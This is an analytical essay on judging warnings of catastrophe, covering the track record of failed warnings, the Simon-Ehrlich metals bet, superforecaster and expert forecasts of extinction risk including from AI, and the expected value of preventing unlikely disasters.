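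Another objection is that the argument draws too strong a conclusion from too little evidence. Suppose there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in all, and our other evidence gives the smaller total a probability of only 1 percent. We are certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is small, but have only a one in 1,000 chance of it if the total is large. Learning that we are among the first 200 billion therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 1 percent to 91 percent, without any new information about wars, diseases or machines.

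The self-indication assumption favours the larger total here by a thousand to one, which cancels this effect and returns the probability to 1 percent. But it also makes us almost certain that the universe is crowded before we have looked for anyone else in it, so many people are unwilling to accept it.

In *The Noonday Argument* (2021), the astronomer Brian Lacki rejects the reasoning at an earlier stage. He objects that it penalises a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it contains. Taken to its extreme, this would favour the theory that you are the only conscious being in the world. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki had similarly argued in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that nobody would reject a theory predicting a huge population of intelligent beings on Jupiter just because humans would then be an unusual minority in the solar system.

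Lacki allows that the doomsday argument can work for an outsider. If a visitor who knew nothing about our history picked one human at random from a list of everyone who will ever live, and that person turned out to be number 117 billion, the visitor would have good evidence that the list was not enormously longer. We did not learn our position from a random draw. Humanity's survival was evidence about natural risks because it would have been less likely in a more dangerous world. But people born around now would find about 117 billion births behind them whether humanity was going to last another 900 years or another 900,000, so their position is not evidence for either future.

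## The record of failed warnings of disaster

Sceptics about today's dangers usually point to earlier warnings that failed. People predicted ruin from the national debt in Macaulay's time and mass starvation in the 1970s, and they were wrong, so the sceptics conclude that people who now worry about engineered diseases or AI are probably wrong too. This is premise 2 of the track-record argument. Most people who use it name only a false alarm or two, but two writers have built much stronger versions.

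### The argument at its strongest

In *The AI messiah*, Ryan Briggs (2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in twenty years or two hundred. The man says people will have heaven on earth if they prepare properly and may all die if they don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, with a superintelligent machine in place of God. He gives new claims like this almost no weight because the many earlier ones have all been wrong so far.

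Briggs also responds to the point that intelligent people find the arguments about AI convincing. He says that intelligent people found the earlier claims convincing too, and anyone who deferred to them would have been wrong. He accepts that someone might still find the details of the case for AI risk persuasive, or prefer a different comparison class.

One of his readers suggested such a class. In 1519 an Aztec official could have dismissed a report of strangers in huge ships as one more story about gods, but the empire fell two years later. The track record depends on how the class is defined, because every past claim that a godlike being was coming was false, while many claims that people with much better technology were coming were true.

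Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), considers a narrower class of warnings, leaving out religious prophecies and looking only at popular fears that technology will destroy civilization. He thinks these fears began just after the First World War. Some Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. People first feared ever deadlier weapons in general. After 1945 they feared the blast of nuclear bombs, then worldwide fallout, then a nuclear winter caused by smoke blocking the sun. Meanwhile others predicted collapse from overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

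He finds that these fears developed in much the same way. Intellectuals argue, usually with sound logic, that something would end civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the story without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

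Landau-Taylor's version is strong because he offers a cause for the warnings that doesn't depend on whether they are true. He argues that two world wars convinced people that humanity is bound to destroy itself with technology, so any scenario that fills in the details will find an audience. Suppose that, as a result, people raise the alarm about 90 percent of real dangers and 80 percent of imaginary ones. An alarm would then be only about 1.1 times as likely for a real danger as for an imaginary one, so hearing it would be weak evidence that the danger is real.

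Even if this is right, it only cancels the evidence that a warning would otherwise have provided. The danger remains as probable as it was before anyone mentioned it, and that probability may be high or low. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its merits, and that technology's power to destroy grows over time. He wants a complete argument before he believes a prediction, and he thinks the usual gap lies between "possible in principle" and "happening soon". That is a useful place to look, but we have to read each argument to find out whether it has that gap.

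### Coffee, typewriters and the printing press

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has joked about past warnings. In posts collected as *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he shared a thread about the historical backlash against coffee and added, "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". He also mocked a 1910 newspaper's claim that free public libraries were almost as great a menace as opium joints, and a 1955 claim that abolishing the typewriter would make war less likely. He was more serious at a United Nations event in 2026. According to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century.

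LeCun relies both on these comparisons and on his view that current systems are far less capable than people fear. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that the printing press had helped people spread misinformation but that its benefits were overwhelming. He conceded that this kind of trade-off makes no sense to someone who thinks the risk is existential, but he called that belief "a big jump". He and his opponents disagree about whether the belief is justified, and the history of coffee has no bearing on that question.

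In 2024 Scott Alexander asked what the coffee example could prove. It shows that people once worried about something harmless, which everybody already knew. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, whether half of all warnings are false or 95 percent are, so finding one is no evidence for either figure. If a warning drawn at random turned out to be false, that would favour the higher figure by 1.9 to 1.

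Alexander noticed that he had enjoyed an equally bad argument for his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. This shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but they have also called perpetual motion machines impossible and been right.

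The most charitable reading Alexander could find is that people cite one failed warning to remind others of many more. But people who remember moral panics can also remember dangers that society took seriously too late, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tension between the European powers before 1914. A list of false alarms therefore helps people judge the next warning only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks almost nobody has tried to show that they are, and he admits that requiring such evidence would rule out most of what people say in these debates.

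### The cases the argument leaves out

Any possible disaster belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether people warned of it and whether it happened:

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| People warned of it | Lead poisoning from petrol, which doctors warned about in the 1920s | The worldwide famines predicted for the 1970s |
| Hardly anyone warned of it | The smallpox epidemics in the Americas after Europeans arrived | Harm from the countless new things that nobody feared and that proved safe |

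The argument from failed warnings uses only the top right cell. To find out how often warnings come true, we also need the top left cell. To find out whether warnings have any predictive value, we also need the bottom row, which shows how often disasters happen without a warning.

Suppose people introduced 10,000 new things over some period and warned that 100 of them would cause disasters. Five of those 100 did, and so did 5 of the 9,900 that nobody had warned about. In this example, 95 percent of the warnings were wrong and half of the disasters came without warning. The warnings were still very informative, because something people had warned about was 99 times as likely to cause a disaster as something they hadn't.

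People tend to remember failed warnings more than correct ones. A complaint about typewriters is funny enough to circulate seventy years later, whereas a correct warning soon looks like something everybody knew. Landau-Taylor adds that careful thinkers often describe a scenario without saying that it will happen or when. Their warnings are hard to score, so a list of failures will contain too many predictions from less careful people who named a date.

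A fair count would start with warnings chosen before anyone checked how they turned out, for example every disaster that one newspaper warned of in a given decade. It would also need a deadline and a fixed standard for what counts as coming true. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on answering people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", contains a much rougher attempt by Will Petillo. He excludes religious prophecies and considers only warnings that many relevant experts supported. He scores the fear that population would outgrow food as false, the hole in the ozone layer as true but averted, climate change as probably true if nobody had acted, and nuclear war as a real danger that people have avoided so far.

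Petillo concludes that expert-backed warnings have more often than not described real threats to human existence. His four cases, which he says he listed from memory, are far too few to support that conclusion. It is also doubtful that ozone loss could have killed everyone. But his list overlaps considerably with Landau-Taylor's, and they judge some of the same warnings in opposite ways. They disagree mainly about what it means for a warning to fail.

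### Mistaken, premature or averted

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, there may never have been a danger, the danger may still lie ahead, or people may have prevented the disaster. All three cases look the same the day after the predicted date, so to tell them apart we have to know how the disaster was supposed to happen.

The protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is the clearest case of prevention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the layer. In 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The danger was real, since the damage had started before most of the cuts, and levels of the gases in the atmosphere fell after people stopped making them.

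Landau-Taylor says the normal operation of industry was able to solve problems such as these gases, smog and acid rain. But he also says most wealthy countries required the clean-up by law. Legislators would have had no reason to require it if nobody had told them about the pollution. These warnings were useful, even though the popular fear that pollution would make the world uninhabitable was wrong.

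The year-2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read "00" as 1900. Engineers spent years repairing them, and there were few serious failures when the date came. Sceptics point out that countries that had made little effort also had few problems. The comparison is reasonable but provides limited evidence, because some of those countries had fewer computers or had bought them more recently, and much of their software came from Western companies that had already repaired it.

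The year 2000 computer bug can count as both an averted disaster and a mistaken prediction. Engineers could test for the bug by setting a computer's clock to the last minute of 1999 and waiting. The narrow warning that unrepaired programs would fail was true, and people acted on it. Some people also predicted mass death and the collapse of society. That prediction was never tested, because people repaired many of the world's computers in time, but badly prepared countries had only mild problems, which suggests that it was greatly exaggerated.

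Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning worked, so that claim needs separate evidence. For the ozone layer, scientists have measured both the gases that deplete it and the hole itself. Petillo credits global cooperation with preventing nuclear war, but deterrence and luck may have mattered as much, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Premature warnings are the hardest to recognise, because until the disaster happens they look like mistaken ones. In 1976 American officials feared that a new swine flu would become a pandemic like the one in 1918, and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus hardly spread. The officials were wrong about that virus, but people who warned more generally of another deadly pandemic were proved right in 2020.

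Many warnings are also conditional. Scientists predicted that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. There has been no such war, so the lack of a nuclear winter does not count against their forecast. Observations of smoke from large fires are a better test. Landau-Taylor says that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as the models predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 dispersed faster than expected.

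Sometimes the outcome is less bad than the prediction. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. War came seven years later, and bombers destroyed large parts of many cities, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 1600s. Baldwin's warning was wrong about collapse, but it would still have been useful to anyone deciding whether London needed air-raid shelters.

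### Were the doomers right?

In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 argues that several supposed false alarms were correct. Machines did put textile workers out of work, as people had warned. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Socrates complained that writing would weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone now recites long poems by heart. algon33 also says that television destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no evidence for this claim.

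algon33 concedes that the warnings were only partly right and thinks that the benefits of these changes, above all of books, were much greater than the harm. But that is a judgment made by people who grew up with the changes. Someone from an oral culture might regard the loss of memorised poetry as exactly the disaster Socrates had feared. So whether a warning came true can depend on whose values we use to score it.

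A reader of the essay objected that these examples were as carefully chosen as the sceptics' own, and that one could just as easily list the many failed predictions of the Rapture, including one from the month before the essay appeared. The reader thought the claim that humans exaggerate new threats was testable, and that answering it would take an unbiased set of cases. The reader is right, and both sides need such a set. The essay shows that several stock examples of false alarms are poor ones, but it can't show how many warnings come true.

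Another reader noticed that the essay contains only warnings of social or moral decline. These are easier to get partly right than predictions of catastrophe, because customs change all the time and someone usually misses the old ones. Even if every such warning had come true, that would be little reason to expect human extinction.

### Starting from 5 percent

Suppose that 5 out of 100 past warnings had come true, and that all 100 were about as specific and well supported as a new one. A sensible starting probability for the new warning would be about 5 percent (Laplace's rule gives 6 in 102, or 5.9 percent). The sceptic would be right that most past warnings had failed, and the new one would probably be a false alarm too. But that record would not be a reason to ignore the danger, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

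Specific evidence then changes the probability. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. If engineers find evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if the alarm is false, the odds become 10 to 19 and the probability rises to 34 percent. If the evidence favours a false alarm by ten to one, the probability falls to about half a percent. Evidence favouring a real danger by 19 to 1 would raise the probability from 5 to 50 percent. A fairly short technical investigation could therefore matter more than the whole history of warnings.

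The figure of 5 percent also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose that among the other 95 warnings, 65 were mistaken, 10 described disasters that people averted, and 20 concern dangers that may still lie ahead. If nobody had ever acted on a warning, at least 15 of the 100 disasters would have happened. Those 15 are 19 percent of the 80 warnings whose outcome we know.

The 5 percent figure is the chance of disaster when people respond to warnings as they usually do, so it is not a good reason to ignore a warning. Most drivers warned that their brakes are failing never crash, largely because they get the brakes repaired.

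### How old are warnings of extinction?

Warnings of human extinction need separate treatment because nobody could record one that came true. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the parallels between AI forecasts and religious narratives, acknowledges this at the start. The top left cell of the four-way table, for warnings that came true, will therefore always be empty for extinction.

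The record still has some value because, as Thomas argued, survival can be evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how many serious warnings there have been. If people have been predicting extinction for thousands of years, the failed predictions might add up to substantial evidence.

The Social Science Research Council traces the first recorded predictions of the end of the world to Jewish tradition in the first century, when some people saw the rebel leader Simon bar Giora as a possible messiah. But the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, author of *X-Risk* (2020), thinks such prophecies have little in common with warnings of extinction. Prophets of the last judgment expected history to end with justice done, and other traditions expected the world to perish and begin again. Neither group predicted that humanity would disappear for good while the universe carried on.

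According to Moynihan, people could hardly conceive of human extinction until modern times. Many ancient and medieval thinkers believed that nature could not permanently lose anything valuable. In the seventeenth century astronomers accepted that whole planets could be destroyed, but they assumed that other worlds were full of beings like us. By the 1770s scholars were calculating the odds of a comet hitting the Earth, and around 1800 people began to suspect that most of the universe is lifeless. Even then the danger seemed remote. Many Victorians expected evolution to replace humans with something better, and extinction became a matter for governments only after the invention of nuclear weapons.

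Moynihan's history weakens Briggs's comparison, because most of the failed prophecies Briggs counts made a different claim from the one people now make about AI. Briggs could reply that he is comparing the people as well as the claims. If humans have always been drawn to stories in which everything ends soon unless we mend our ways, a scientific version may owe some of its appeal to the same weakness. This is possible, but Moynihan also describes the opposite weakness. For centuries learned people were sure that humanity could not be lost, because they found it hard to believe that nature would allow such a waste. They were wrong, but lists of failed warnings leave out this kind of error.

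The record of warnings about technology alone is very short. Landau-Taylor's history contains eight before AI: deadlier weapons in general, nuclear blast, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If each danger had carried an independent 5 percent chance of ending civilization, we would still have had a 66 percent chance of surviving all eight. Our survival therefore favours "no risk at all" over "5 percent each" by only 1.5 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because several of the eight overlap and some of the dangers have not passed. After eight failed warnings in a row, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a one in ten chance of being right, but with so few cases that figure comes mostly from the prior.

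## How forecasts and wagers based on the past have fared

Two of those eight warnings came from Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famine, and he also expected a growing population to run short of minerals. In 1980 he agreed to bet on minerals, which made the mineral warning one of the few warnings of disaster with a deadline and a fixed way of scoring it.

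### Five metals

Ehrlich's opponent was the economist Julian Simon, who thought that shortages lead people to cure them. When a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, recycle it, look for new supplies and invent substitutes. Simon expected these responses to leave the price lower than it had been before the shortage. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and ten years. The bet worked like this:

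1. Take the amount of each metal that $200 would buy in September 1980, or $1,000 worth in all.
2. Work out what the same amounts cost in September 1990, adjusting for inflation.
3. If the total has risen, Simon pays Ehrlich the difference. If it has fallen, Ehrlich pays Simon.

All five metals became cheaper in real terms, tin and tungsten by more than 60 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* reports that the basket's real price fell by 36 percent. That matches the cheque if the two men counted in 1990 dollars, because consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, making the original $1,000 equivalent to about $1,580.

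Several researchers have replayed the bet over other periods to see whether Simon was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tried every starting year from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods out of 99. Other methods give other winners:

| Analysis | How it scores the bet | Share Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|---|
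| Kiel and colleagues | Whole basket, every ten-year period, 1900–2008 | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Whole basket, every 25-year period, 1900–2008 | 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900 | About half |
| Human Progress | Price in hours of work, every ten-year period, 1900–2019 | 45.8% |
| Human Progress | The same, leaving out years when the United States was at war | 30.1% |

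The 99 periods in the first row overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than 99 independent periods would be. The period starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1951, and only ten separate decades fit between 1900 and 2008. Winning 61.6 percent of ten decades means winning about six, and a fair coin often lands heads six or more times in ten tosses.

The last two rows measure prices in hours of work, which is not the measure Ehrlich and Simon bet on. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about 30-fold, while the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold, so the metals became far cheaper in hours of work. This is a good measure of what workers can afford, but wages can rise faster than the price of a metal even while the metal is getting scarcer. The final row also applies a clause that cancelled the bet if the United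 States was at war on the day it ended. The analysis counts Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars, which removes a third of the bets.

Simon's win was weak evidence for his view of scarcity. Suppose he had a 50 percent chance of winning in any decade if he was right about scarcity, and a 20 percent chance if Ehrlich was right, because a recession can push prices down even when supplies are shrinking. His win would then favour his view by 2.5 to 1, enough to move an undecided observer from 50 to 71 percent confidence in it. He would also have won with a broader basket. Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that an index of 42 commodities fell over the same decade. But commodity prices tend to rise and fall together, so the extra commodities add less evidence than the same number of independent wins would.

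The longer record supports Simon more strongly. Real prices of the five metals are close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Hannah Ritchie, who did the analysis for Our World in Data, sides more with Simon for this reason. She points out that his original challenge was about long-run prices, and that prices over ten years mostly reflect politics and the business cycle.

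A different measure could also have changed the winner, and the two men disagreed about which measures mattered. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new set of bets, which he refused. One was that there would be less fertile cropland per person in 2004 than in 1994. Researchers quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* ruled that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won it, simply because the population had grown so much. But the food supply per person has increased since the 1980s, so Simon could have won a bet on how well people eat.

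### Forecasters with a track record

Hundreds of scored forecasts can separate skill from luck, which a single bet can't do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions that specialists made about politics and economics in the late twentieth century. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, or than a forecaster who extrapolated base rates, such as how often leaders lose office. These forecasts covered one, three or five years.

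Tetlock and his colleagues later ran tournaments to find people who could do better, and called the best of them *superforecasters*. To estimate the chance that a prime minister will lose office this year, a superforecaster typically starts with how often prime ministers lose office in a year. If one in five do, she starts at 20 percent, raises the figure if the governing coalition is splitting, and revises it as news arrives. This is Kahneman's outside view followed by an adjustment, and it works well for questions that have many similar past cases and are settled quickly.

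Most of the evidence for forecasting skill covers two years or less. Someone can learn from a hundred forecasts about the next six months because she sees the results while she still remembers her reasons, but nobody has learned to forecast the year 2100 this way.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. The tournament had four stages:

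1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Then they could revise them.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Everyone read the forecasts and arguments of the other teams and made final changes.

Because the organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, they offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for arguing persuasively.

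A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The totals below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI from an Economist article quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

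| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction, whereas Ord considers engineered disease the greater danger.

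In their forecasts about disease, participants moved far from their base rates. One question asked whether a natural disease would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which implies a chance of about 21 to 24 percent by 2100. The final median was 8.14 percent among experts and 3.62 percent among superforecasters. Most thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better general health had made such a plague much less likely. They may well be right, but the superforecasters' answer is about a sixth of the base rate, so it depends mainly on their judgment about modern medicine.

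Most teams started from a base rate of zero for attacks with biological weapons, because no past attack had been large enough to count. They disagreed about whether to include failed attempts and how hard it is to make a sufficiently deadly germ.

Both groups forecast a rising risk from engineered diseases rather than simply extending the past. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of such diseases, converts the forecasts into yearly risks. For an engineered disease that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, the superforecasters' yearly risk is 0.04 percent before 2030 and 0.06 percent from 2030 to 2050. The experts' figures for the same periods are 0.18 and 0.35 percent. The report describes the tournament's forecasts as the best estimates feasibly available and uses them as its default, but notes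 that the changes are small compared with the spread of opinion and that only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risks.

### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining specialist knowledge with forecasting skill would produce agreement, but it did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they would not be embarrassed if their forecasts for 2100 proved wrong. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

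The format may partly explain the gap. Participants who commented on the results described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and replies that took more than a week. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Richer conversation might have narrowed the gap, though it is hard to know by how much.

People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for disease and nuclear war. They could have a shared reason for all three, such as a low opinion of governments, or some people could simply be readier than others to write down large numbers. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. One of the institute's employees expected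 the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a figure like 0.38 percent.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

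### The first results

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and weak evidence suggested it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

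This is a limited success for people who forecast from the past, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For example, someone who predicts each year that there will be no nuclear war will be right every year until there is one.

The largest surprises came from technology. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

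The four results were far from independent, since AI improving faster than expected largely explains all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities, as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1. Either figure is evidence about who understood the pace of AI, which is a separate question from who is right about extinction.

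Forecasters also sometimes overestimate how fast technology will advance. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

Some forecasts about AI have continued to underestimate progress. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well the best system would do in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming test. The median answer was 14 percent, rising to 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), results published soon afterwards suggested that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

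Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skill. One probable reason for the miss is that people thought the test sounded hard and did not extend the recent trend.

Superforecasters seem to have learned from these surprises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert's date was two years later.

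### Does being wrong about speed matter for extinction?

There is a good case that forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk of extinction from AI. That risk depends partly on whether people will build a sufficiently powerful system by 2100, and forecasters who expected slow progress probably made that probability too low. Faster progress also leaves less time to make the systems safe. And forecasters who relied too heavily on the past for one question may have done so for others.

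The opposing answer is that the disagreement about extinction was mostly not about speed. The most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators, even though they were far apart on the chance that AI would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. This is a fairly weak test because only 38 questions were scored, but it doesn't support the idea that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

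Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38 percent came from a 50 percent chance that people build such an AI by 2100 and a 0.76 percent chance that it then kills everyone. If they became certain that people would build it, their estimate would only double, to 0.76 percent, still about a quarter of the AI experts' figure. To get closer to the experts, they would have to change their minds about what happens once such a system exists, including whether early arrival makes it more dangerous, and scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence about that.

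So the errors justify a higher estimate from anyone who was relying on powerful AI being a long way off. They give someone who expects it soon and thinks people will keep control of it much less reason to raise theirs.

### Betting on the end of the world

People who distrust forecasts often suggest a bet, because it forces both sides to state exactly what they expect. But someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win, and lesser catastrophes can cause the same problem. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* describes a wager on whether there would be a nuclear exchange. The bet was cancelled if either man died or became incapacitated before the debt was due, so the man who bet on war could win only if it spared them both. Even then, he would have needed to find something to buy with the money. There was no war, and he offered the winner a bottle of wine.

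The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this in 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky could spend the money before the catastrophe he was betting on, but Caplan had to trust him to pay if it didn't happen.

The bet is also a loan. Repaying twice the amount after 13 years means paying about 5.5 percent interest a year above inflation. If the $100 only kept pace with inflation, the bet would make sense for Yudkowsky only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was above 50 percent. If he could invest it at 3 percent above inflation, he would have about $147 by 2030, so he would break even at a 27 percent chance of doom. Somebody who could not borrow at less than 5.5 percent above inflation might take the deal with no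 fear of AI at all. We can therefore infer roughly what each man believes from the terms only if we also know what a loan was worth to him.

A payment in 2030 would also be weak evidence. It would favour the view that there is no danger over the view that there is a 50 percent chance of doom by 2030 by only two to one, and it would barely favour it over a 5 percent chance. Such bets form a biased public record, because the only ones anyone will ever see settled are those the optimists won.

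Early in 2026, Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager that was not about extinction. He offered to bet, in effect, that ordinary economic life would continue for three years. One of his conditions was that no occupation in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories would lose half or more of its jobs by 14 February 2029.

Readers noticed that some of the categories are so narrow that deBoer could lose even if AI had changed nothing. One asked how often a category had halved in three years before AI, which is the base rate deBoer would have needed. The Bureau publishes figures for about 800 detailed occupations. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of halving for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one doing so would be 55 percent. Another reader suggested counting only occupations with at least a million jobs.

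With better terms, deBoer's wager would be a useful test of claims that AI is about to transform the economy, but it would provide little evidence about extinction risk. Someone who accepts the tournament experts' estimate of a 6 percent risk of extinction by 2100 could consistently bet on deBoer's side, because that risk, spread evenly over the years, is only about 0.24 percent in any three-year period.

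## From a probability to an attitude and a policy

Someone who expects deBoer to win his bet could still want governments to spend far more on preventing extinction. A bet depends only on how probable an outcome is, but a decision about prevention also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much it costs to make it less likely. The track-record argument can at most show what probability the evidence supports. People often treat it as also showing what attitude is reasonable for someone who accepts that probability, and what people should do.

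### Paying to prevent something unlikely

Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, according to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in David Thorstad's 2025 blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*. A woman starting that drive can be almost certain that she will arrive and has no reason to feel anxious, but she should still wear her seat belt. Suppose the belt halves her risk, and she pays for small improvements in safety as if her life were worth $10 million. Avoiding a one in two million chance of death is then worth $5 to her, and fastening the belt takes a few seconds.

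Greaves and MacAskill think the same reasoning applies to governments. They suggest that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save, on average, about 83,000 of the 8.3 billion people now alive, at roughly $12,000 each. Rich countries often pay millions of dollars to prevent one death on the roads. The one in 100,000 figure is a judgment that isn't based on a track record, but it would have to be several hundred times too high for the spending to be worse value than road safety.

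### Repeated losses and repeated risks of ruin

Suppose the driver also has a 1 percent chance each week of getting a $100 parking fine. Over twenty years she should expect about ten fines, and she can budget for them. If she instead had a 1 percent chance each week of dying, her chance of surviving the twenty years would be about one in 35,000. She can earn back the money for a fine, but if she dies, she has no later weeks in which to recover.

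Averages can hide this difference. Suppose a large number of firms each have a 99 percent chance of growing by 10 percent in any year and a 1 percent chance of going permanently bankrupt. After a century, their average wealth would be about 5,000 times its starting level, but 63 percent of them would be bankrupt. The average is so high only because the surviving firms are so rich. Humanity is like a single firm, so the success of others can't make up for its ruin.

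A small yearly risk of extinction is therefore very serious if it lasts. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad, points out that this gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

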